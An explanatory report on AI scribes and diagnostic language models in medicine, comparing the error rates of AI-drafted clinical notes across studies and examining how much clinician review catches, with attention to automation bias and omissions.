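# Clinician review of AI in medicine: drafted records compared with unreviewed diagnosis and treatment advice

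## What separates drafting a medical record from reasoning about a patient?

Doctors and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to write clinical documentation, which includes visit notes, summaries, letters and replies to patients. They also use it for clinical reasoning, which means working out what is wrong with a patient, how urgent it is and what to do. Most of the newer tools for either job run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text.

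Whether AI drafts a record or reasons about a patient, the usual safeguard is clinician review. A clinician checks the output, and can change or reject it, before it enters the record, reaches the patient or causes an action. This review involves quite different work depending on what the clinician is checking.

### From conversation to signed note

The best-known documentation tool is the ambient scribe, software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation. In *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, the family physician Mara Gordon describes using one in her New Jersey practice. She asks the patient for permission, starts an app on her phone and puts the phone on the desk. Speech recognition software separates her voice from the patient's and from those of any relatives in the room. After the visit, the software transcribes the recording, and an LLM turns the transcript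 into a note in the standard format for that specialty and type of visit. Gordon reads the draft, edits it and clicks "sign". She is then responsible for its content, and most vendors have doctors sign a user agreement that says so.

At the University of California, Irvine, the scribe drafts up to four standard sections of the note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the "assessment and plan", where the clinician says what she thinks is wrong and what she plans to do about it. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians there about what they change before signing. Some scribes also draft patient letters, referrals and discharge letters, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England.

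Errors can enter at any step. Gordon warns that scribes sometimes confuse "I do" with "I do not", which can reverse a patient's answer about a symptom such as chest pain. Clinicians at Irvine told Guo and colleagues about a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss someone else's chemotherapy orders, and the discussion was included in the note.

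### From symptoms to a diagnosis or an order

A diagnostic system starts from much the same material, the patient's account, but has to produce something that nobody in the room has said yet. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) describe the typical sequence in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*. The system takes in the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging, then proposes a differential (a list of conditions that could explain them) with a brief rationale and possible next steps. Some systems also fetch earlier results, draft an order for a test or a drug, and queue it for a clinician to sign.

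Patients use other systems before a clinician is involved. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a triage tool in the health service's app that adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then either directs the patient to a service (a GP, a pharmacy, A&E, self-care advice) or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. If the answers go to a clinician, somebody looks at the case before much happens. If the app sends the patient to a pharmacy, then judging by the announcement's wording, the patient may follow that advice before any clinician has checked it, which makes it unreviewed output.

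### How common these tools are

About three in ten US physicians use AI for documentation. In January and February 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) collected answers for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. Because the 28% includes billing codes, it doesn't measure the use of AI scribes alone. At about the same time, Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, asked 3,151 members a narrower question and found that 29% used AI for voice-based documentation, as TechTarget reported in *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half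 of the physicians in a newer Doximity survey used AI every day, and their use was spreading from administration into clinical decision support such as literature searches.

The British figures are harder to reconcile. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs were using a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations, and that another 23% had used one and stopped. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs from August 2025, found that 14% were using one. Derksen and colleagues' sample was younger and more male than the GP workforce, but weighting the answers raised their figure to 43%. The gap therefore probably comes from the dates, or from who chooses to answer a survey about AI scribes. The tools are spreading with official support. In January 2026, NHS England announced a registry of 19 suppliers who certify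 themselves against its standards (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*). The GPs in Derksen and colleagues' survey named 34 products.

### An invented consultation

Suppose a 58-year-old man sees his doctor about a dry cough that has lasted three weeks. His wife, who is with him, mentions that she had a blood clot in her lung last year. He says that penicillin once gave him a rash. The doctor says the cough may be caused by acid reflux and suggests trying a treatment for it.

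The scribe's draft records the blood clot as part of the husband's history. This is a hallucination, meaning content stated as fact that neither the source material nor established medical knowledge supports. The draft also doesn't mention penicillin. This is an omission, meaning the output leaves out clinically relevant information or a needed action. In the assessment, the draft changes "possibly reflux" to "cough due to reflux". Nobody in the room claimed to know that reflux was the cause, so this is also a hallucination, though a less obvious one.

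The doctor reads the draft between appointments. She spots the blood clot and deletes it. She hesitates at the reflux line because she remembers being unsure, but the sentence reads well, so she leaves it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. She doesn't notice that the penicillin rash is missing. She signs the note with two residual errors, errors still present after review. The next doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic won't find the rash in the record.

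AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which is the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. The rash could have been missed because of complacency, or just because a missing sentence is hard to notice.

### What the reviewer can check against

The doctor could have caught all three errors. The wife's account of her clot, the remark about penicillin and the word "possibly" are all in the transcript, and the doctor remembers them for a while. The great advantage of reviewing a note is that an answer exists and the reviewer heard the patient give it.

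The advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because the transcript can also be wrong. If speech recognition turns "I do not" into "I do", a note that repeats the error will still match the transcript. Someone can catch the mistake only by listening to the audio or remembering the conversation. Gordon notes that most scribe companies delete the recording after a set period. Clinicians who rely on scribes may also recall their patients less well, AHRQ suggests, because people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. The Dutch trade magazine ICT&health describes a University of Edinburgh review of 27 publications, in which clinicians reported not recognising their own AI-written notes, or remembering a patient less well at the next visit. These reports are anecdotes and can't be used to estimate how often this happens. According to the same review,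 a scribe may also miss what a patient expresses through gestures, facial expressions or other nonverbal cues.

A diagnostic system given the same transcript might propose reflux, but the transcript isn't enough to establish whether that is right. Suppose a heart clinic had started the man on an ACE inhibitor two months earlier, and nobody mentioned it during the visit. ACE inhibitors are blood-pressure drugs with dry cough as a well-known side effect. Reflux would then be a sensible but wrong explanation of everything said during the visit. A reviewer who compares the suggestion with the transcript line by line will find no fault in it, and she may well agree with it because she has the same incomplete information.

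To catch this error, the doctor has to ask about new medicines or open the heart clinic's letter, then redo the reasoning with at least one more fact than the system had. That takes time, which the tool was supposed to save. She will find out whether she was right some weeks later if the cough stops when the patient comes off the drug, but she may never find out if it clears up without any change in treatment.

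Some reasoning is easier to check. A clinician can compare a dose with a reference table, or a proposed antibiotic with the patient's list of allergies. But the allergy check works only if the list is right, and in the invented case it is wrong because a scribe left out the rash and a doctor signed the note. Eileen Kim, an internist at the University of California San Diego whom Gordon interviewed, worries that an overloaded doctor will let an error into the chart and that another AI tool will then read the chart and spread the error.

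### Reasoning inside the note

The scribe writes down what happened, and the diagnostic system works out what it means. The two jobs overlap in the assessment and plan, because that section of the record consists of reasoning about the patient. If the scribe drops the word "possibly" there, the change looks like a slip in wording, but the record now contains a diagnosis that no clinician has made.

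Clinicians at Irvine repeatedly told Guo and colleagues that drafted records misstated diagnoses. One said the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. Others had seen drafts focus on a side issue and turn a keyword into a separate diagnosis, split one condition into several, or add old diagnoses to the current plan because someone had mentioned them. A psychiatrist called the drafted assessments "severely lacking" because so much of the work is inferring what patients mean from what they say.

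Gordon describes a harder case, a patient with metastatic cancer who did not believe the diagnosis despite several conversations with her, his oncologist and his surgeon. The scribe's note recorded that he had been misdiagnosed. Comparing the note with the transcript might not have helped much, because the patient presumably thought he had been. The note presented his belief as a medical fact, and it took a doctor who knew the case to recognize the error.

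Some people also use AI scribes for more than drafting records. Of the 216 current scribe users who described their use to Derksen and colleagues, 20 (9%) used the software for help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms, suggesting possible diagnoses or cross-checking a management plan. They regard this as going beyond the intended use. The label on the product is therefore a poor guide to what a reviewer needs to check. A reviewer can check the history in a note against what the patient said, but needs to take a second look at the patient to check the assessment.

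### Levels of autonomy

Another way to sort these systems is by how much they may do without a person. Ye and colleagues, in their survey of medical LLMs, use four levels and illustrate most of them with an MRI scan:

- L0, inform. The system explains what an MRI is. It gives no advice about any particular patient.
- L1, transform and aggregate. The system pulls structured information out of records and combines it, for instance by extracting the medication list from a discharge note.
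- L2, decision support. The system advises on whether an MRI is appropriate for this patient. It takes no action, so a clinician must review the advice and decide.
- L3, supervised agents. The system assembles the earlier results, drafts the order for the scan and queues it. Nothing happens until a clinician signs.

Each level has the unsolved problems of the levels below it, so an agent that drafts orders can still hallucinate, just as a system that answers general questions can. Ye and colleagues also explain the pressure to move to higher levels. At L2 the clinician has to turn the system's text into orders and messages by hand, which adds work and can cause copying errors. L3 removes that step, but the clinician then has a queue of items to approve, and busy people approve them too readily or stop paying attention to them.

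The scale's highest level is supervised action. Independent action appears only as a future possibility. Agents would carry out low-risk steps without asking a clinician each time, but only steps the institution had approved in advance, and under explicit policies and access controls. Practice has already gone somewhat further, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals.

Scribes don't fit neatly into one level of this scheme. Turning a conversation into a structured note is L1 work, but writing the assessment and plan can become L2 work, and a draft that waits in the record system for a signature follows the L3 routine. The levels help identify who acts, but they are less useful for working out how a reviewer would know that the output is wrong.

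### Four situations to compare

AI output can be a record or a judgement, and a clinician may or may not check it first. This gives four situations, and the evidence on safety looks different in each.

| | Without clinician review | With clinician review |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Errors in the draft as the software produced it | Errors left in the note after a clinician has edited and signed it |
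| Reasoning | Diagnosis, triage or treatment advice that takes effect before a clinician has looked | The decision a clinician reaches after seeing the system's suggestion |

Comparing the two cells in the same row shows what review adds if the studies used similar systems and counted errors the same way. Comparing documentation with reasoning is much less reliable, because a wrong pronoun and a missed cancer can each count as one error, and researchers may count errors per sentence, per note or per patient.

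The first cell also needs careful interpretation, because a researcher who examines drafts before any clinician has reviewed them is measuring what would enter the record if everyone signed without reading. Gordon says she always reads hers carefully, but Kim's description of colleagues who see too many patients to "adequately review everything" suggests that some doctors don't.

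## How often are AI-drafted notes wrong before a clinician reads them?

About one AI-drafted note in three contains an error that a careful reader would want to correct. Two counts published in 2026 support that figure, but their methods differed so much that the agreement is probably partly luck. With other definitions of an error, the share of faulty drafts ranges from 6% to 97%. Errors that could seriously harm a patient are rarer, and appeared in about one draft in twenty in the one study where physicians rated drafts from their own clinics.

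### Counting notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion is something said during the visit that the software attributed to the wrong person or should have left out. The physicians gave 242 drafts (68%) a perfect score, so about 32% had at least one problem that the physician thought carried some risk.

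On Taylor's form, the wife's blood clot in the invented consultation would be an accidental inclusion, not a hallucination. If such errors also count as hallucinations, the pilot's rate is between 11.5% and 20.8%, depending on how many drafts had both kinds of error and how many inclusions were merely irrelevant.

These figures are probably too low. The physicians compared the drafts with their own memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and nobody checked the ratings against a recording. A physician who has forgotten a remark won't notice that the draft lacks it. The participants were also early adopters, who may be more forgiving of the software than their colleagues would be.

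Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked for errors without relying on human memory. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Some of the consultations were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, some were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note twelve times, listed 13,678 possible errors, and discarded those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another developer, GPT-5.5, then each tried to refute every remaining candidate, and a third model settled disagreements. After this, 618 candidates were left, spread over 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

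The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a patient's name or sex, or turned "yesterday" into the wrong calendar date. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would be less likely to make these errors. Without these two kinds of error, the rate falls to 24.8%. The rate also varied between recordings, from 28.3% for notes from the American ones to 43.4% for the British ones, and between products, from 21.3% to 42.3%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because one received transcripts while the other two worked from audio.

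One author, a physician, checked 21 of the surviving errors and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 that she checked, so the reported errors are likely to include few false alarms. The authors build tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in people worrying about scribe errors, while scribe companies have the opposite interest.

### From sentences to notes

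Errors look much rarer when counted per sentence. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes against the consultation transcripts and marked 191 sentences, or 1.47%, as hallucinations. Two doctors read each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

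A scribe buyer who sees 1.47% in one brochure and 31.3% in another might think that one product is twenty times better. Most of the gap could come from the denominators alone. Suppose each sentence has a 1.5% chance of being a hallucination, and a note has 30 sentences, close to the average of 29 in this study. Each sentence then has a 98.5% chance of being fine. If errors fall independently of one another, the chance that all 30 sentences are fine is 0.985 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 64%. The share of notes with at least one hallucination is the rest:

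1 − 0.985^30 ≈ 0.36, or 36% of notes.

The doctors called 84 of the 191 hallucinations "major", meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The same calculation for major hallucinations alone gives about 17% of notes.

Errors don't really occur independently. A muddled conversation can produce several in one note, which still counts as only one note with errors. The census by Fox and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They estimate that their 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, because separate searches often caught the same one. If 265 errors were spread randomly across 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would contain at least one, but the actual figure was 31.3%. Another way of removing duplicates gives more distinct errors, which would mean more clustering. So converting the sentence rate to 36% of notes probably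 overstates the share with errors somewhat, but 36% is much closer to the truth than 1.5%.

The sentence rate also doesn't describe any particular product, because it pools 18 experiments of 25 notes each, in which Asgari and colleagues tried different instructions and workflows. When the model had to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, it produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. With another set of instructions it produced three. In one experiment doctors wrote the notes themselves, and the total of 450 notes (18 times 25) seems to include theirs.

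The rate is also old, since it comes from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. It excludes speech recognition errors because the model worked from finished transcripts. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for the scribe company Tortus AI at the time, and the company invites GPs to sign up for its software on the same website where it presents the findings.

### What the scribes get wrong

A hallucination is more likely to be serious than an omission. In the Asgari study, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. In Taylor's pilot, physicians gave one of the two highest severity ratings to 9 of 41 hallucinations and 7 of 64 omissions.

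Scribes also leave out important information. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers marked 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions, 286 of them major. They found 84 major hallucinations, so a note was more likely to lack something important than to contain an important invention. The low hallucination rates that some vendors advertise can therefore be misleading, because a scribe can lower its rate by writing less.

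About a fifth of the major hallucinations were in the plan, where the next clinician looks for instructions. Most "negation" errors, in which the note reverses what somebody said, were also in the plan. Taylor's physicians reported similar trouble with treatment instructions. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which nobody had proposed, and another included an incorrect instruction for the patient to keep taking the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

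In the three products that Fox and colleagues tested, the largest group of errors, 111 of 618, concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. In another, the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it.

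As with the inaudible answer, the products often made up a plausible detail when one was missing instead of leaving a gap. One scribe named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, in one case after the doctor had said that an examination wasn't possible. The scribes also recorded planned steps as completed. One note listed an ECG as done when the patient still had to book it.

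Another type of error doesn't fit well into the usual categories of omission and invention. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed the choice to a wrist brace. Two products recorded the thumb splint as applied because they included the doctor's first suggestion but missed the correction. All the examples of this error come from that consultation, so its frequency is unknown.

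Opinions differ more about how severe the errors are than about the errors themselves. Taylor's physicians judged that 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error with a risk of serious harm. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 errors (77%) as critical, meaning they would plausibly change clinical action or safety. That percentage is high partly because the AI models had already removed most of the trivial errors before anyone graded the rest. "Would plausibly change clinical action" is also a less strict standard than a risk of serious harm.

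### How the counting rule changes the count

Fox and colleagues tested their own method by having Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction.

Under the original instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error if there was a defensible reason to do so or if the case was uncertain. Under the new one, it had to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, even if the point was minor or arguable. The share of candidates it accepted as errors in the same notes rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

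| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if a reasonable reviewer would correct it | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Using a different AI model to judge the notes, under the same instruction, doubled the share judged faulty. The figure of one note in three therefore depends largely on using Claude Opus 5 as the judge, with a rule that sets a high bar for calling a note faulty. Under the looser rule, nearly every note counts as faulty, but most clinical notes would probably fail that rule, whoever wrote them.

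The clinicians' reviews don't settle which rule is right. Fox and colleagues showed the same two clinicians 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians considered all 13 to be real errors. That suggests the 31.3% is too low. However, these clinicians agreed with 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept any flagged item.

Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, employees of a scribe vendor, in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The software may have raised too many false alarms, or the clinicians may have missed many errors. If the clinicians missed many errors, having a clinician read the note is a less reliable safeguard.

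The count of omissions is especially sensitive to the rule. In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, while Fox and colleagues put them at 23.1%. Newer scribes might leave out less, but the method explains much of the difference. A reviewer can easily confirm a wrong dose from the transcript, but a missing fact is an error only if it belonged in the note, and a reviewer told to reject candidate errors can nearly always argue that it didn't. The models accepted 32.2% of the candidate dose errors and 6.1% of the candidate omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models rejected a quarter because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, but a doctor who looks for allergies only under "allergies" may miss one recorded in another section.

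The studies disagree much less when compared by the share of notes with errors instead of the number of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in Taylor's pilot.

This confusion extends beyond scribes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so the range presumably mixes units as well as models and tasks. The checklist also mentions a review of 30 summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

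### Is a reasonable inference an error?

People disagree about error rates partly because they disagree about what a note is for. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical documentation software company Augnito, argue that many supposed hallucinations are competent medical writing. They had an LLM write notes from 100 anonymised consultations and a second LLM check every claim in the notes. When the checker had to reject any claim that nobody had directly stated, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they gave it medical reference material and told it to accept paraphrases and inferences that a trained clinician would make, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

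Some of the criticism of the literal checker is clearly right. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and it flagged lisinopril because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril. An error rate that counts these differences in wording as errors is useless.

Their main example is harder. A man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. His doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders tests, including one for the bacterium that can cause ulcers. When the man asks whether it's serious, the doctor says they'll need to do some tests. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the AI's note lists peptic ulcer disease and gastroesophageal reflux disease.

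Vachhani and colleagues count both diagnoses as supported. Doctors often leave the obvious unsaid, and a note with no assessment is a poor guide for the next reader. If developers penalised every inference, they might end up with software that accurately records what was said but leaves out what it meant. An ulcer is also a sensible thing to suspect here.

But the note is supposed to record what this doctor concluded, which medical knowledge can't establish. The doctor may have suspected an ulcer and deliberately waited for the test. Vachhani and colleagues use "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as the example when they explain which inferences are acceptable, but the actual note leaves out "likely", just as the reflux note dropped "possibly".

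The same note describes the patient as "alert, in no acute distress". Vachhani and colleagues accept this as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation they print contains no vital signs. The phrase is probably true of a man who can walk in and hold a conversation, but nobody reported observing it. Software that adds plausible findings to notes of in-person visits may also add them to notes of telephone visits, as two of Fox and colleagues' three products did. The note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, a measure that multiplies years of smoking by packs per day. He said he had smoked for about fifteen years but never said how much.

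The sensible distinction is probably between changes in wording and new clinical content. Writing "emesis" for "vomiting" is fine, but a diagnosis the doctor didn't make, or an examination finding nobody reported, is an error unless the draft presents it as a suggestion for the doctor to confirm. The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% doesn't settle what counts as an error, because two reviewers can reach the same average while objecting to different claims.

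This dispute affects the 31.3% figure from Fox and colleagues less than it might seem. Their models could reject a candidate error as a defensible inference by the scribe, so the count already excluded many of the disputed cases.

### Notes written by people

Doctors also make mistakes in notes, so an error rate for AI scribes means little without a rate for doctors. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, but other researchers did.

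Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used 97 real visits from October 2024. Suki AI's scribe generated one note for each visit, and a specialist who hadn't been there wrote another from the recording and transcript. Two reviewers rated both notes without knowing which was which. The researchers worked for Suki AI or had ties to it.

Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) compared more products on fewer cases. They gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to UW Medicine (2026), and 30 blinded raters scored the notes on ten aspects of quality. The recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. The scores for the noisy visit come from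 Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that carried a news report on the study. The scores for two other visits come from epocrates, a medical reference service.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* similarly compares AI with physicians, but on the notes emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to another team. These notes summarize a patient's care rather than record one conversation.

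| Comparison | Measure | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues, 97 visits | Notes with a hallucination | 20% | 31% |
| Palm and colleagues, 97 visits | Average quality, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| VHA, back pain with background noise | Quality, out of 50 | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| VHA, chest pain | Quality, out of 50 | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| VHA, heart failure | Quality, out of 50 | 38.4 | 32.8 |
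| Emergency handoff notes | Correctness, out of 5 | 4.90 | 4.52 |
| Emergency handoff notes | Patient safety, out of 5 | 4.50 | 4.06 |

Human notes score higher than AI notes in every row, but the gap varies widely. Palm and colleagues found hardly any difference in overall quality, but their reviewers preferred the AI's note more often than the human's (47% against 39%), perhaps because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. They excluded recordings with very poor sound. The VHA researchers included background noise, and the AI scribes' score fell sharply while the clinicians still did well. The VHA result is probably more relevant to a noisy clinic.

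The 20% for human notes is surprisingly high. The specialists may have written things that the recording didn't support, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call something a hallucination. If they were, the 31% for AI is inflated too, and the 11-percentage-point difference is more informative than either figure.

Quality scores are also a poor substitute for counting errors, because a note can lose points for being badly organised and still be accurate. Raters don't always agree on the scores either. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency notes, on an earlier version of the VHA's scale, had a correlation of 0.07. Palm and colleagues reported good agreement on most of their criteria, so the scale can produce more consistent ratings.

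Asgari and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about AI. They cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. The AI's notes had about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions each with their best instructions. But a different team counted the human errors, and Asgari and colleagues tested their instructions on the same consultations they had used to refine them. Notes that their own clinicians wrote from the transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. This comparison is fairer, though it covers only 25 notes.

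In these scribe comparisons, all the people who wrote notes worked from a recording or a transcript, as an AI scribe does. A doctor who writes her own notes has seen the patient, but she may be writing from memory in the evening, after seeing many others. She is unlikely to record the patient's name as Gemzar, a cancer drug, but she may well forget to mention his rash from penicillin. To find out which note is safer, researchers would have to record ordinary visits, let the doctors write their usual notes, and count the errors in those notes and the scribe's by the same rule.

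## How many of those errors does clinician review remove?

Nobody has measured this well for AI-drafted notes. In the most direct test, which used draft replies to patients, physicians caught about a third of the errors. In an older audit of dictated notes, physicians removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. Review therefore removes far fewer errors than most patients would assume from a doctor's signature.

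### Faulty replies that physicians approved

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested clinician review in a simulation published in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to check 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages, edit them as needed and "send" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic information about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a diabetes complication that can be fatal without prompt treatment.

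PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average physician let through two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would have concluded that these physicians had reviewed the drafts carefully.

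Nine in ten of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and three in four considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect automation complacency, in which the 14 good drafts made the physicians less vigilant about the other four. If they're right, a more accurate product would lose some of its benefit because physicians would check its drafts less carefully.

The study was small, so if 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the share of similar physicians who would catch it could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. All 20 worked from drafts, so the result doesn't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

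An earlier experiment by Shan Chen and colleagues does compare clinicians' replies to patients with and without an AI draft. It dates from 2024 and used GPT-4, so its error rates are mostly of historical interest. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes the design, in which clinicians answered a question from each of 100 simulated cancer patients. Of GPT-4's drafts, 58% were safe and usable without editing, and 7.7% posed a safety risk if left unedited. The errors in the risky drafts were mostly about the patient's overall condition or how urgent it was, much like those in the two worst drafts in Biro's simulation.

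The more lasting result is that the replies clinicians wrote without a draft differed significantly in content from GPT-4's drafts and from the replies clinicians wrote with one. The researchers read this as early evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The assisted replies weren't necessarily worse, since a draft can include useful advice that a hurried doctor would skip. But review is supposed to add the doctor's own judgement, and it adds less if the draft has already shaped what she thinks the reply should contain.

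### Why notes may be different

The share of errors that physicians caught in Biro's simulated messages may not apply to visit notes, because those physicians had never met the patients. A doctor who signs a visit note has just heard the conversation and often knows the patient from earlier visits. If the note lists a drug that nobody mentioned, she has a decent chance of noticing.

To catch most of the simulation's errors (the blood clot, the ketoacidosis and the old vaccination advice), physicians had to think through the medicine again, which is closer to reviewing a diagnosis than to checking a record. The typo in the drug name was the only error of the kind a scribe might make. At least 13 of 20 physicians missed it too, which is a little worrying.

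Physicians may also behave differently when the patients are real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including pilots in live record systems. Clinicians in those pilots used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. A busy doctor who dislikes a draft can ignore it and write her own reply, but doctors had less reason to do this in the simulation.

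Other differences make notes harder to check. A reply is usually a few sentences long, while the notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences, so an error is easier to miss. The doctor may also read the note hours after the visit, between other patients. The volunteers in the simulation presumably knew that researchers would look at their edits, and people tend to be more careful when watched.

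Doctors probably catch more than a third of the hallucinations in their own notes. There is less reason to be hopeful about omissions, because having been in the room helps only if the doctor still remembers what the patient said.

### What clinicians change before signing

Scribe companies and hospitals can easily compare a draft with the signed note, so there is plenty of data on editing. In Taylor's pilot, clinicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note and left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

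Draft quality alone can't explain that wide a range, because all of these physicians used the same product and most worked in family practice or internal medicine. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), which counted changes in everyday and clinical terms, found a similar spread. In that study, 28 people (13.5%) edited heavily, probably restructuring whole drafts, and four (1.9%) accepted theirs with almost no change.

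The share of words a clinician changes is a poor guide to the share of errors they catch. In the invented consultation about the cough, the doctor could have restored "possibly reflux" by adding one word. She could also have reformatted half the note as bullet points and still left out the penicillin rash. A note may also go unedited because it was already correct.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edits from 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine by content, and one edit could fall into several categories. Orders for tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Clinicians corrected doses, drug names and the side of the body, and changed one diagnosis of a muscle disease to a suspected drug reaction after a negative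 test. They also changed "due to" to "likely due to", the correction that the doctor in the invented case failed to make. Such changes in certainty appeared in only 4.1% of the edits.

So clinicians do correct important errors. But Guo and colleagues had no audio and did not check whether the signed notes were right, so they could count the changes clinicians made but not the errors they missed. The sample also included only edited notes.

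Many edits add information the software never had, rather than correcting its errors. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined the assessment and plan in notes from 30,000 visits recorded by an ambient scribe company. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change unsupported by the model's input. A doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit, or something a nurse mentioned in the corridor. Several of the researchers work for Abridge, a scribe company, and all had ties to it, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this figure. They wanted to train models on the edits, and found that doing so naively taught the models to make things up.

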